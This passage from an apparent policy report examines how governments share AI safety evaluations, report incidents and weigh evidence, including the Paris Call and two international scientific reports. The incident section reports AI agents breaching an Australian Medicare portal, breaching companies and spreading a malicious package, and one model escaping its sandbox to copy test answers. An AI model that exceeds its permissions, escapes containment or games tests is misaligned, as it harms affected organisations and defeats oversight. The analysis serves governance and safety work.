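Britain's dependence also affects countries that rely on its tests. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work on Mythos, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A South Korean official told MLex that American influence over model releases had made the leading institutes uneasy. If the best-funded institute can lose priority access without public notice, a smaller one cannot plan a joint test around an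 unreleased American model.

### Selective disclosure and repeat tests

Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible, publishing an evaluation's purpose and method but withholding details that would help someone misuse the model or spoil the test for later use. Evaluators then need a specific reason to keep something secret, and readers without clearance can still judge whether the test addressed the right question.

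Much of the information a reader needs is safe to publish. An evaluator can report the number of tasks and attempts, the time and money spent on elicitation, the margin of error, and whether the safeguards were on. Exact attack prompts are clearly harmful to publish because they would help criminals directly. Elicitation techniques are harder to classify, because another team may be unable to reproduce a high score without the technique that produced it, but publishing that technique may give attackers what they were missing.

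Teams also need more than a description of the method to find mistakes. In the Network's pilot, a published summary would not have revealed the fault behind Singapore's first arithmetic score. The teams found it only by exchanging code and transcripts.

Evaluators who withhold details from the public should therefore share more of them with at least one other institute. That institute could rerun the sensitive test, or read the logs if it has no access to the model, and then state publicly whether it agrees with the result. For everyone else, the evaluators could publish a set of harmless tasks that use the same software and scoring. A team abroad that matched their scores on those tasks would have some assurance that the software worked, though it would still have to trust the evaluators' results on the dangerous tasks.

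Evaluators could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the withheld questions, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A researcher who gained access years later could then check that the questions were the originals.

Canada's approach works only if an institute may reveal what it is testing for. It doesn't work for the benchmark in the American order, which is classified, so foreign governments can't tell what level of ability triggers a review. Semafor reports that organisations from the American left and right jointly asked the administration to publish its AI security framework, which it had declined to do.

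### What could widen access

Governments have tried bilateral agreements most often. Britain has worked with the United States on model security, has a partnership with Canada, and signed a pact with Australia in Canberra in 2026, according to Security World Market. British and Australian ministers presented their pact as a way for trusted partners to keep ahead of fast-moving risks, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks*. Two governments can set up secure channels and common handling rules far faster than ten can. But an agreement between Britain and Australia does not oblige an American company to provide a model, or release either country's institute from confidentiality terms it has already signed.

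When Britain next renews a testing agreement, it could ask the developer to approve in advance the sharing of certain results with named foreign institutes. Evaluators would then not have to seek consent during an urgent case. The developer could let them share scores and warnings while excluding attack methods.

Exchanging staff who have security clearance would let a foreign evaluator read the full logs without any file leaving the building. The British–Canadian partnership mentions staff exchanges as a possibility. Such exchanges would be easiest among Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, which already share intelligence closely, and hardest for Kenya. The June export order would have caused trouble even for a visitor with clearance, because it applied by nationality.

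Several institutes would work on a model at a shared secure test site, where the model would stay on guarded computers and staff would check every result before it left. This would protect the weights and could give smaller members computing power they lack. The Network has not announced a site of this kind. Developers would have to agree to install their models there, and a site in Europe holding American models would need the US government's approval. Remote access to computers in the United States would avoid moving the weights, but the US government could still cut off that access.

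Institutes already publish methods and summary scores, as Britain's did for Mythos, and the planned public repository could make such results easier to find. Publishing costs little and also reaches countries outside the Network. A summary can alert a central bank to a risk, but it doesn't give a foreign institute enough detail to check the test.

In 10 Downing Street's statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*, at the end of November 2026, Burnham offered to open the British institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. The statement did not say whether this would include results from unreleased models. Britain can share its staff's skills and its software on its own authority, but sharing results obtained under a confidential agreement may require the developer's consent, and sometimes the US government's.

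Institutes can practise on open-weight models without asking anyone's permission. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Institutes that can obtain and run such a model's weights can examine its internals and exchange complete logs, except for details too dangerous to circulate. However, they would be studying the model after release, when nobody can recall it, and they would learn little about an American system they had never seen.

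## Incident records and a common repository of results

A government that can't test a model before release can still learn from incidents after its release, even without an access agreement. But someone has to notice each incident, report it to the right office and describe it in terms that officials in other countries can use.

### What a usable record needs

Developers need a definition that tells them which events to report. Officials will miss most of the warnings if it covers only deaths and major damage, but a small office won't be able to read all the reports if it covers every odd test result. The OECD separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could have caused it, so that a reporting scheme can collect both without confusing them.

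A severity scale helps the recipient decide how quickly to act. It should rate incidents by what could have happened as well as by the harm done. An agent that breaks into a hospital's server and changes nothing has done little damage but has shown that it can get in.

The starting point of an incident-reporting deadline matters as much as its length. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both states count the time only from when the developer learns of the incident.

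Incident reports should go to a named office with staff on duty. Developers in California report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law doesn't require anyone to warn a foreign ministry if a model has entered its computers.

Reporting an incident is also risky, because an engineer may lose her job and a company may face a fine or a lawsuit. Protecting the engineer is easier to justify, since a company with full immunity would have less reason to prevent the next incident. One compromise would bar courts from using the report as evidence but leave the company liable for the damage.

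Finally, someone must decide what to publish and when. Publishing details early can alert attackers to an unfixed vulnerability, but if the details are never published, other developers may repeat the mistake. California's agency is due to publish anonymized annual summaries, from which researchers abroad will learn little about what caused the incidents.

### Why national counts don't add up

The incidents of summer 2026 show how much an incident count depends on the counting rule. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) lists the best-known ones. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its Claude models had breached real companies because a testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Meta's Muse Spark breached another company after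 a similar error. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got out of its sandbox (an isolated test environment) and copied test answers from GitHub. The table adds OpenAI's breach of an Australian health portal in June.

| What is counted | OpenAI, Hugging Face | Anthropic | Meta | Moonshot AI | OpenAI, Australia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate failures by a developer or tester | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
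| Outside organisations breached | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Reported deaths or injuries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting affected computers would give a much higher total. In one of Anthropic's three cases, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems.

Legal definitions differ in the same way. California's mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, so most of these events would probably fall outside it. The EU's AI Act also counts serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

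Countries must also decide which incidents to count as their own. If the United States counted incidents by the developer's location and Australia counted them by the victim's, their combined total would include a breach involving an American developer and an Australian victim twice. If they swapped rules, neither would count it. Giving every incident a shared reference number would solve this problem and let countries keep their own thresholds.

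Details of incidents are more useful than totals. According to InfoCom, Kimi K3's sandbox was based on the British institute's testing framework, presumably the Inspect software that other members of the Network have used. A full account of how the model got out of the sandbox would help those members secure their own tests.

### The Medicare breach

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. On 19 June 2026, between about 4 and 5 am in Canberra (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into the agency's Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released to parliament in November.

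The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. Asked to research medical spending, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password, had read parts of the internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records.

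| Period in 2026 (Australian dates) | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August: until OpenAI had recorded the breach internally | Up to 54 days | Monitoring agents while they run; better intrusion detection at the agency |
| 12 August to 10 September: until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 29 days | A reporting deadline that starts at discovery |
| 10 to 11 September: until staff saw the email | About 36 hours | A contact point with staff on duty day and night |
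| 11 to 15 September: until staff confirmed the vulnerability | 4 days | A standard form saying that a model had already used the flaw, with logs attached |
| 15 to about 19 September: until the Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials knew | About 4 days | Sending the first report to the national cyber authority as well |
| About 19 to 24 September: until the public announcement | About 5 days | A publication date agreed with the company |

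OpenAI notified the agency 83 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had a record of what its agent had done. The company found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A reporting deadline could not have helped while neither side knew of the breach, but an obligation to monitor agents with internet access, and to stop one that starts sending commands to someone else's server, might have. Services Australia also missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

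A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have brought the notice forward by two weeks, to 27 August. A 72-hour limit would have brought it forward by 26 days, to 15 August, which was still 57 days after the breach. Either limit could have brought the notice forward further, because the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, and its staff may have known earlier.

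Existing laws fit this case poorly. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and here that organisation had noticed nothing. California's definition of a reportable incident probably doesn't cover a breach with no injury or catastrophic risk, and a report there would have gone to Californian officials. Australia needed a rule requiring developers to promptly tell a country when their model has entered its systems.

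OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public and called the matter a "security vulnerability". Staff found it in a daily sweep and began checking whether the vulnerability was real, with a weekend in between. The email said that a model had used the flaw, but an inbox for tips was a bad place to admit to a break-in.

The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. The institute belongs to the Network, so it would have been well placed to warn colleagues abroad had it known sooner. However, the Network's mission statement doesn't mention incident reports, and its members have announced no channel for them.

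Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Albanese disclosed it 97 days after it happened. The government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October around 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reports. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, CNA reports. The letter had 499 signatories by 19 October, according to InfoCom.

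Punto Informatico's *Oltre 400 scienziati chiedono la supervisione dell'AI* reports three recommendations. Organisations that build, deploy or test models with hacking skills should immediately adopt much stronger containment, starting by keeping these models disconnected from outside networks by default. An international body should set standards for containment and for making models behave as intended, and keep a register of containment failures. Organisations should report every security incident involving such a failure, and the reports should eventually become public.

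Containment failure is a good trigger because officials can act on it before anyone is hurt. Kimi K3's escape would qualify even though the model breached no outside company. The Medicare breach is a harder case because the agent apparently had permission to use the internet and went beyond what it was supposed to do there. The body would have to decide whether exceeding a permission counts as escaping.

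Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) points out that publishing a letter doesn't create the body or give it legal power over any laboratory. The signatories say that voluntary commitments by companies are not enough, but the register would also depend on such commitments unless governments made reporting compulsory.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He argues that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. The signatories partly agree, and their letter calls some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. LeCun's argument is a good reason not to treat a badly isolated test as proof that AI threatens humanity. It barely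 weakens the case for a register, since engineers routinely learn from records of ordinary failures, but it could support having existing cybersecurity agencies keep the register.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. According to Punto Informatico, she said this because the Act covers the whole development cycle. The Commission has powers that the proposed body would lack, and in late August it asked more than 30 AI companies for details of their safety and security measures. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

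That may be enough for Europe. But the Act's duties cover models on the EU market, and the agent in the Medicare case was internal. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach to EU officials, the Australian government would still have had to rely on them to pass on the warning.

### How far aviation is a guide

Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales' AI institute, who signed the letter, compared the proposed body to independent investigations of air accidents, which let the whole industry learn from one failure (UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*). He also said countries could cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations, according to Arab48.

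In aviation, countries have their own regulators but follow common rules for investigating accidents, set out in Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country of its operator, may send representatives. Investigators aim to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. They should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if possible, though some countries finish late or publish nothing.

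Under such rules, Australia would have led the inquiry into the Medicare breach instead of being offered a briefing by OpenAI. The United States would have taken part as the country of design, and OpenAI would have supplied technical advice.

Aviation also has protected channels for reporting minor errors, including one that NASA has run in the United States since 1976. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, and analysts remove names before they share the report. AI developers could offer their engineers a similar channel for reporting near misses.

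But AI incidents differ from air crashes in some important ways. People notice a crash, whereas both OpenAI and the Australian government overlooked the Medicare breach for weeks. Crash investigators can recover a flight recorder, but the record of an AI agent's actions is stored mostly on the developer's servers, so a foreign investigator needs the company's help to read it. The nearest substitute for a flight recorder would be a rule requiring developers to keep complete logs and hand them over after a breach.

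Publishing a full report is also more dangerous for AI incidents than for air accidents. An account of how an agent got into a server may help the next attacker, whereas a report on a cracked wing rarely helps anyone bring down another aircraft. The lessons of a crash also stay relevant for decades because the aircraft type keeps flying, while a developer may replace a model before the inquiry ends. The longest-lasting lessons from AI incidents are therefore likely to be about test environments, permissions and monitoring, which developers reuse from one model to the next.

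The Chicago Convention also binds nearly every country, including the United States and China. No AI agreement has anything like that reach.

### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November 2026 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call, also published as the Paris Declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, which has four main provisions on evidence:

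- Policymakers, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It will build on existing work, including the Network's, and focus on misuse and loss of control.
- They will publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format so that readers can compare them.
- They will create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests.
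- They are committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They also "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, losses of control and warning signs. They will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

The commitments on evaluations are more specific than those on incidents. The signatories agreed to publish findings in a standard format, but they set no deadline for reporting an incident and named no office to receive the report. They also didn't list incident records among the repository's possible contents, so it could open without an entry on the Medicare breach.

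To agree on a standard format, the signatories will have to decide how flexible a report template should be, which the Network's members did not resolve in February. They will also have to decide which findings are sensitive. The Paris text doesn't restrict secrecy in the way Canada's institute recommends, so a company could withhold a finding simply because it is embarrassing.

Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers who raise concerns about systemic risks. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use. These promises would cover an internal agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

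### Who signed, and does it matter?

Official lists of the signatories disagree. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft
- Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face
- Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia

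Four civil-society and research groups signed too: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri.

The Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI and the civil-society groups. Leaders of the three added countries attended the meeting, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, so the Dutch government may have mistaken attendees for signatories. News reports from the following day still gave six countries, which is the safer figure. The texts also differ slightly, since the French and Dutch versions name "verification" among the areas where results are urgent and the Canadian version does not.

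*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the talks. Al Bayan found no official EU representative among the participants. The shorter list includes only two of the Network's ten members, Canada and France. The number rises to four if the Dutch list is right, but Australia is on neither list.

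The French safety group CeSIA says the Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Much of the Call's wording is also easy to satisfy. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could change little and still claim to comply.

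The French presidency defends the declaration as the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response, ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports. This description is generous, since the Call itself cites the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Governments and developers sign the same text less often, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, welcomed the business leaders' presence. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways, Libnanews reports. A loosely worded text leaves room for governments that want to share findings without adopting common regulations.

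CeSIA is right that nobody can enforce the Call. A repository could still start without sanctions, since the signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic, which already publish some safety results. It would need a host, a budget, an agreed format and a rule for correcting errors, and the Call provides none of these. The Call remains open to new signatories, but as of early December 2026 there appear to be no public reports of later signatures or of steps towards the repository.

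## How international scientific reports weigh the evidence

Governments may get test scores from one institute and incident reports from another, and they need to know what the evidence shows as a whole. Two groups of scientists now assess this for them. One, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published editions of the International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and February 2026. The other, the UN Panel, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive one is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. Both groups rely on other people's studies, so it matters who chooses the authors, checks the drafts and can change the text.

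### Two mandates

The governments that met at Bletchley in November 2023 asked for the International AI Safety Report. Bengio's team issued an interim version in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025. It covered a wide range of problems, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The team then published a short update in October 2025 on new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and another in November on technical safeguards and risk management.

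For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They also offered more specific scenarios and forecasts, using research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions.

The UN Panel began with an advisory body to the Secretary-General, which spent nearly a year mapping gaps in international discussions of AI and, according to Minkara (2026), concluded that they needed a factual basis grounded in science. Member states promised a panel in September 2024 and set it up on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025). UN General Assembly records show that they adopted the resolution without a vote. It limits the Panel to non-military AI and asks for one "policy-relevant but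 non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs if its members want them.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Who writes it | More than 30 writers led by Bengio | 40 members with three-year terms |
| Who reviews drafts | Outside specialists first, then government nominees, senior scientists, companies and civil-society groups | The members themselves for the preliminary report, with wider consultation to follow |
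| What governments may change | Nothing directly; their nominees give technical comments | Nothing directly; they question the co-chairs up to twice a year |
| How disagreement appears | Alternative scenarios, forecasts and open questions | Conflicting studies and a list of evidence gaps |
| How often | Roughly once a year, with two updates in 2025 | Once a year, plus briefs |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
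| Who supports the work | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec | UN staff, with money or help from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |

### Checking the drafts

The biggest practical difference is in the review process. Specialists comment on early drafts of the International AI Safety Report. A combined draft then goes to an advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior scientists, and dozens of companies and civil-society organisations.

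The UN Panel did not have time for this. Its members first met in March 2026 and produced a report by the end of June, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who chairs the Panel with Bengio, said at the launch that they wrote it in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript. The members call their *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) a foundation for wider consultation with external experts.

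The haste led to some small errors. The members describe a rise in monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser, from between 20 and 30 to 423, as a 1,000% surge, but the increase is at least 1,300%. In their summary they say that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while in the main text they give roughly 60% of American employment and a baseline of 1940. Neither error affects a major conclusion, but outside reviewers might have caught both.

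### What governments can still influence

Unlike the climate panel, neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN Panel needs governments to approve its wording. The nominees who advise on the report give technical feedback, which the writers use "where appropriate". UN Panel members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. At the launch, Bengio cited the "political wrangling" over climate summaries as a reason to separate science from policy.

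This protects the findings but also makes them easier for governments to disown. Governments keep some indirect power. Britain's AI Security Institute provides part of the International AI Safety Report's secretariat, and the General Assembly can reconsider the UN Panel's terms during a review in its 82nd session. That session opens in September 2027, well before the members finish serving in February 2029.

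Members of the UN Panel find it hard to avoid recommending policy. They write that the most urgent shift in governance is from moderating content to regulating the design of whole systems, and that companies need legal incentives to build safer ones. They call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. These are effectively recommendations, and the last one favours the UN itself. Yet when a reporter asked at the launch why the Panel had not recommended an international body to check models before release, both co-chairs said that making recommendations was not their role.

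Disagreement among the members is harder to see, and readers can't tell which findings they argued over or whose view lost. The members declare a "broad consensus" and add that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. She also described the text as the minimum on which all members agree. This implies more agreement than the disclaimer does.

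The Panel is more informative about disagreement between studies. On jobs, it compares an American finding of a roughly 15% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect. The members take the difference as evidence that national institutions matter. They may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, so the two results are not directly comparable.

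Bengio and colleagues use scenarios for the largest uncertainty, the pace of AI progress before 2030. They consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, but do not choose among them. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, although according to a disclaimer it does not necessarily represent his views.

### The American position

The United States has distanced itself from both reports. It had a nominee on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which scientists prepared while Joe Biden was president. The 2026 edition lists nominees from the EU, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries, including China, India and Kenya, but none from the United States. The list may be incomplete, since it begins with the word "including", and it gives no reason for any absence, so it doesn't show whether the United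 States refused to take part. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft still reviewed the draft.

The United States voted against appointing the UN Panel's 40 members in February 2026. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations record. Paraguay cast the other vote against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 member states did not take part. The United States had requested the vote, and Ukraine objected to the Russian member's ties to state institutions, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted the call for a vote.

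The American representative said her government would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reports. She also complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "nontransparent way".

The first objection fits a regulator better than this Panel, which cannot demand access to a model, set rules or tell governments what to do. But the Panel can influence how officials in other countries see American companies, which may be what the US government dislikes. The second objection deserves more attention because it applies to both groups.

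### Choosing the authors

The UN ran an open call with published criteria and received more than 2,600 applications. Three UN bodies reviewed them, the Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole. Readers can tell from this process who could apply, but not why one candidate was chosen over another.

The resolution allows at most two members of the same nationality. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and 34 other countries have one. China and the United States, which build most frontier models, therefore hold four of the 40 seats. This gives more countries a reason to trust the result, but it means the members have somewhat less direct experience of the technology.

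Some members have close links to industry. One of the two Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud (Fudan University, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released*, 2026). Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and keep doing so if appointed. The resolution doesn't provide for public access to these disclosures, although it requires the UN to publish donations to the Panel.

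The American complaint about transparency applies at least as well to the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues describe their review process in some detail but do not explain how they chose the writers. Nearly all the writers work at institutions in Europe or North America. A clear exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing.

Both groups have safeguards against a biased author. A member of the UN Panel has to persuade 39 colleagues from very different backgrounds, while a writer on Bengio's team for the International AI Safety Report faces reviewers from about 30 governments and from rival companies. These safeguards work best against an individual's bias. If most writers share the same training and read the same papers, reviewers may correct their errors without noticing what they left out. The UN Panel is better protected against such omissions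 than the report, which is better protected against plain mistakes.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say their work should help policymakers with an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

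A hypothetical example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a rule would cost a country 10 units and fully prevent a certain harm. Nobody knows if the danger is real, but a study will settle the question in a year. If the danger is real, going without the rule for that year will cause 40 units of harm.

| | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait a year for the study | 50 (40 of harm, then 10 for the rule) | 0 |

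Acting now leads to smaller losses on average if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 20%. Suppose the government can withdraw the rule after a year if the study finds no danger, having spent only 4 units. The threshold then drops to about 9%. A government therefore needs less evidence to justify a measure it can easily reverse. If researchers could finish the study in a month, less harm would occur in the meantime, so the case for waiting would be stronger.

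Policymakers rarely have figures like these for real decisions. Scientists can estimate how likely and how serious a harm is, and how soon better evidence will arrive. But how much it matters if a rule turns out to be unnecessary is partly a political question, which is a good reason for scientific panels not to make the final choice.

Bengio and colleagues respond to the dilemma by describing each risk as concretely as the evidence allows and stating where evidence is missing. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, highlights their coverage of "if-then" commitments, in which a developer decides in advance which safeguard it will apply if a model reaches a certain capability. The developer can then wait for evidence before applying the safeguard, with its response already planned. This works only if tests detect the capability in time, and Bengio and colleagues warn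 that reliable testing before release has become harder.

The UN Panel cites the International AI Safety Report for the dilemma, but its summary puts more emphasis on the risk that evidence may arrive too late to use, and little on the damage a premature rule could do. The Panel calls the problem "serious but not insurmountable" and suggests getting evidence sooner through tests in realistic environments, better methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release.

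Ressa was more balanced at the launch, where she said that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it. Bengio advised governments to look for decisions that would hold up under several possible futures. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). That is his own conclusion as a politician, not a finding of the Panel.

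### Biological weapons in the two reports

Both groups consider whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues devote a seven-page section to biological and chemical risks, while the UN Panel covers them in one entry in a list of evidence gaps and a few passing remarks.

The main finding in Bengio and colleagues' summary is that companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. This is weaker than a finding that the models do help, and it rests on the companies' own pre-release tests.

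The UN Panel writes that studies show AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The first claim is firmer than anything in the other report's summary because it presents a trend as established. The entry cites no study for this claim, although the Panel cites nearly 400 references elsewhere.

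The Panel wrote five months later, so its greater confidence could reflect new evidence, though nothing in the entry shows this. The difference could equally come from condensing a complicated subject into a few lines.

The Panel also covers less of the problem, because its members read the ban on military subjects as excluding biological and chemical misuse in the military domain. The entry therefore deals only with non-state actors, and a government worried that a hostile state might use AI in a weapons programme would need another source.

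Neither passage gives a probability or a defined level of confidence. The climate panel uses terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. Such numbers might be impossible to justify for biological weapons today, but a simpler label could still help, such as one that separates findings confirmed by independent teams from those that rest on a developer's claims.

The two passages draw on much the same knowledge, but they could also lead officials to different actions. Bengio and colleagues report that companies took precautions despite uncertainty, so an official who reads them may ask if her own country should do the same. The UN entry lists the subject among things science can't yet settle, and an official who reads it may decide to fund research first.

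### One chair, two reports

Bengio leads one group and jointly leads the other, so critics can ask why governments need both. The overlap extends beyond Bengio. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report and are members of the UN Panel. Mila, which Bengio founded, helps run the International AI Safety Report's secretariat and says several people from its community contributed to the UN report.

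The UN Panel also cites the International AI Safety Report at least seven times and lists it twice in its references, as if it were two works. It relies on the earlier report for the evidence dilemma and for the point that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A government should not count the two groups' agreement on such points as two independent confirmations.

They defend themselves by saying that they divide the work. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition partly to complement the UN Panel. The Panel's members cover health, farming, education, children's rights and the neglect of most of the world's languages. They describe how machine translation into Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned smallpox into syphilis and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry could use that warning immediately, but it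 would be outside the scope of a report on frontier risks.

The two groups' topics overlap, since both deal with cyberattacks, loss of control, jobs and open-weight models. Some repetition is useful, because the UN report reaches governments that had no nominee on the other panel. Bengio also needs his UN colleagues' agreement, so he can't simply copy his own conclusions into the UN report. Still, Pouget and colleagues wanted two assessments partly to keep the faster one independent. The two organisations don't have separate groups of leading scientists, and a blind spot of Bengio's could affect both. Appointing a different chair for one of them at the next opportunity would have little downside.

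### Evidence that developers keep to themselves

Both groups depend on what companies release, and the UN Panel's members write that even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

In their own account of AI hacking, the members describe how Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which processes video. For the model's discoveries, they cite Anthropic's announcement and an account by Mozilla, which used the model to repair Firefox. They present the discoveries as facts and do not say in the text that Anthropic reported them.

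Bengio and colleagues are more careful on a similar point. They say in their summary that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. They attribute this claim to security analyses by AI companies, so readers know that the companies chose which cases to describe.

A finding that relies on a company can still be correct. Mozilla had its own reasons to check whether the flaws were real, and the British institute had tested Mythos independently by the time the UN Panel wrote. A developer's report of a dangerous ability may be more believable than a claim of safety, because it invites regulation, though it also advertises a powerful product. The greater problem is what companies leave out, because a panel that labels companies' claims still can't account for tests it has never heard of.

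Staff at AI companies help review the International AI Safety Report. They can correct errors that nobody outside the companies would notice, but they can also argue for softer wording. The report's writers decide which comments to accept.

At the launch, Ressa said that giving official statisticians and independent evaluators access to data, while protecting users' privacy, would do much to fill the gaps. Neither group can order a developer to hand anything over, as the European Commission can.

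### How quickly the findings age

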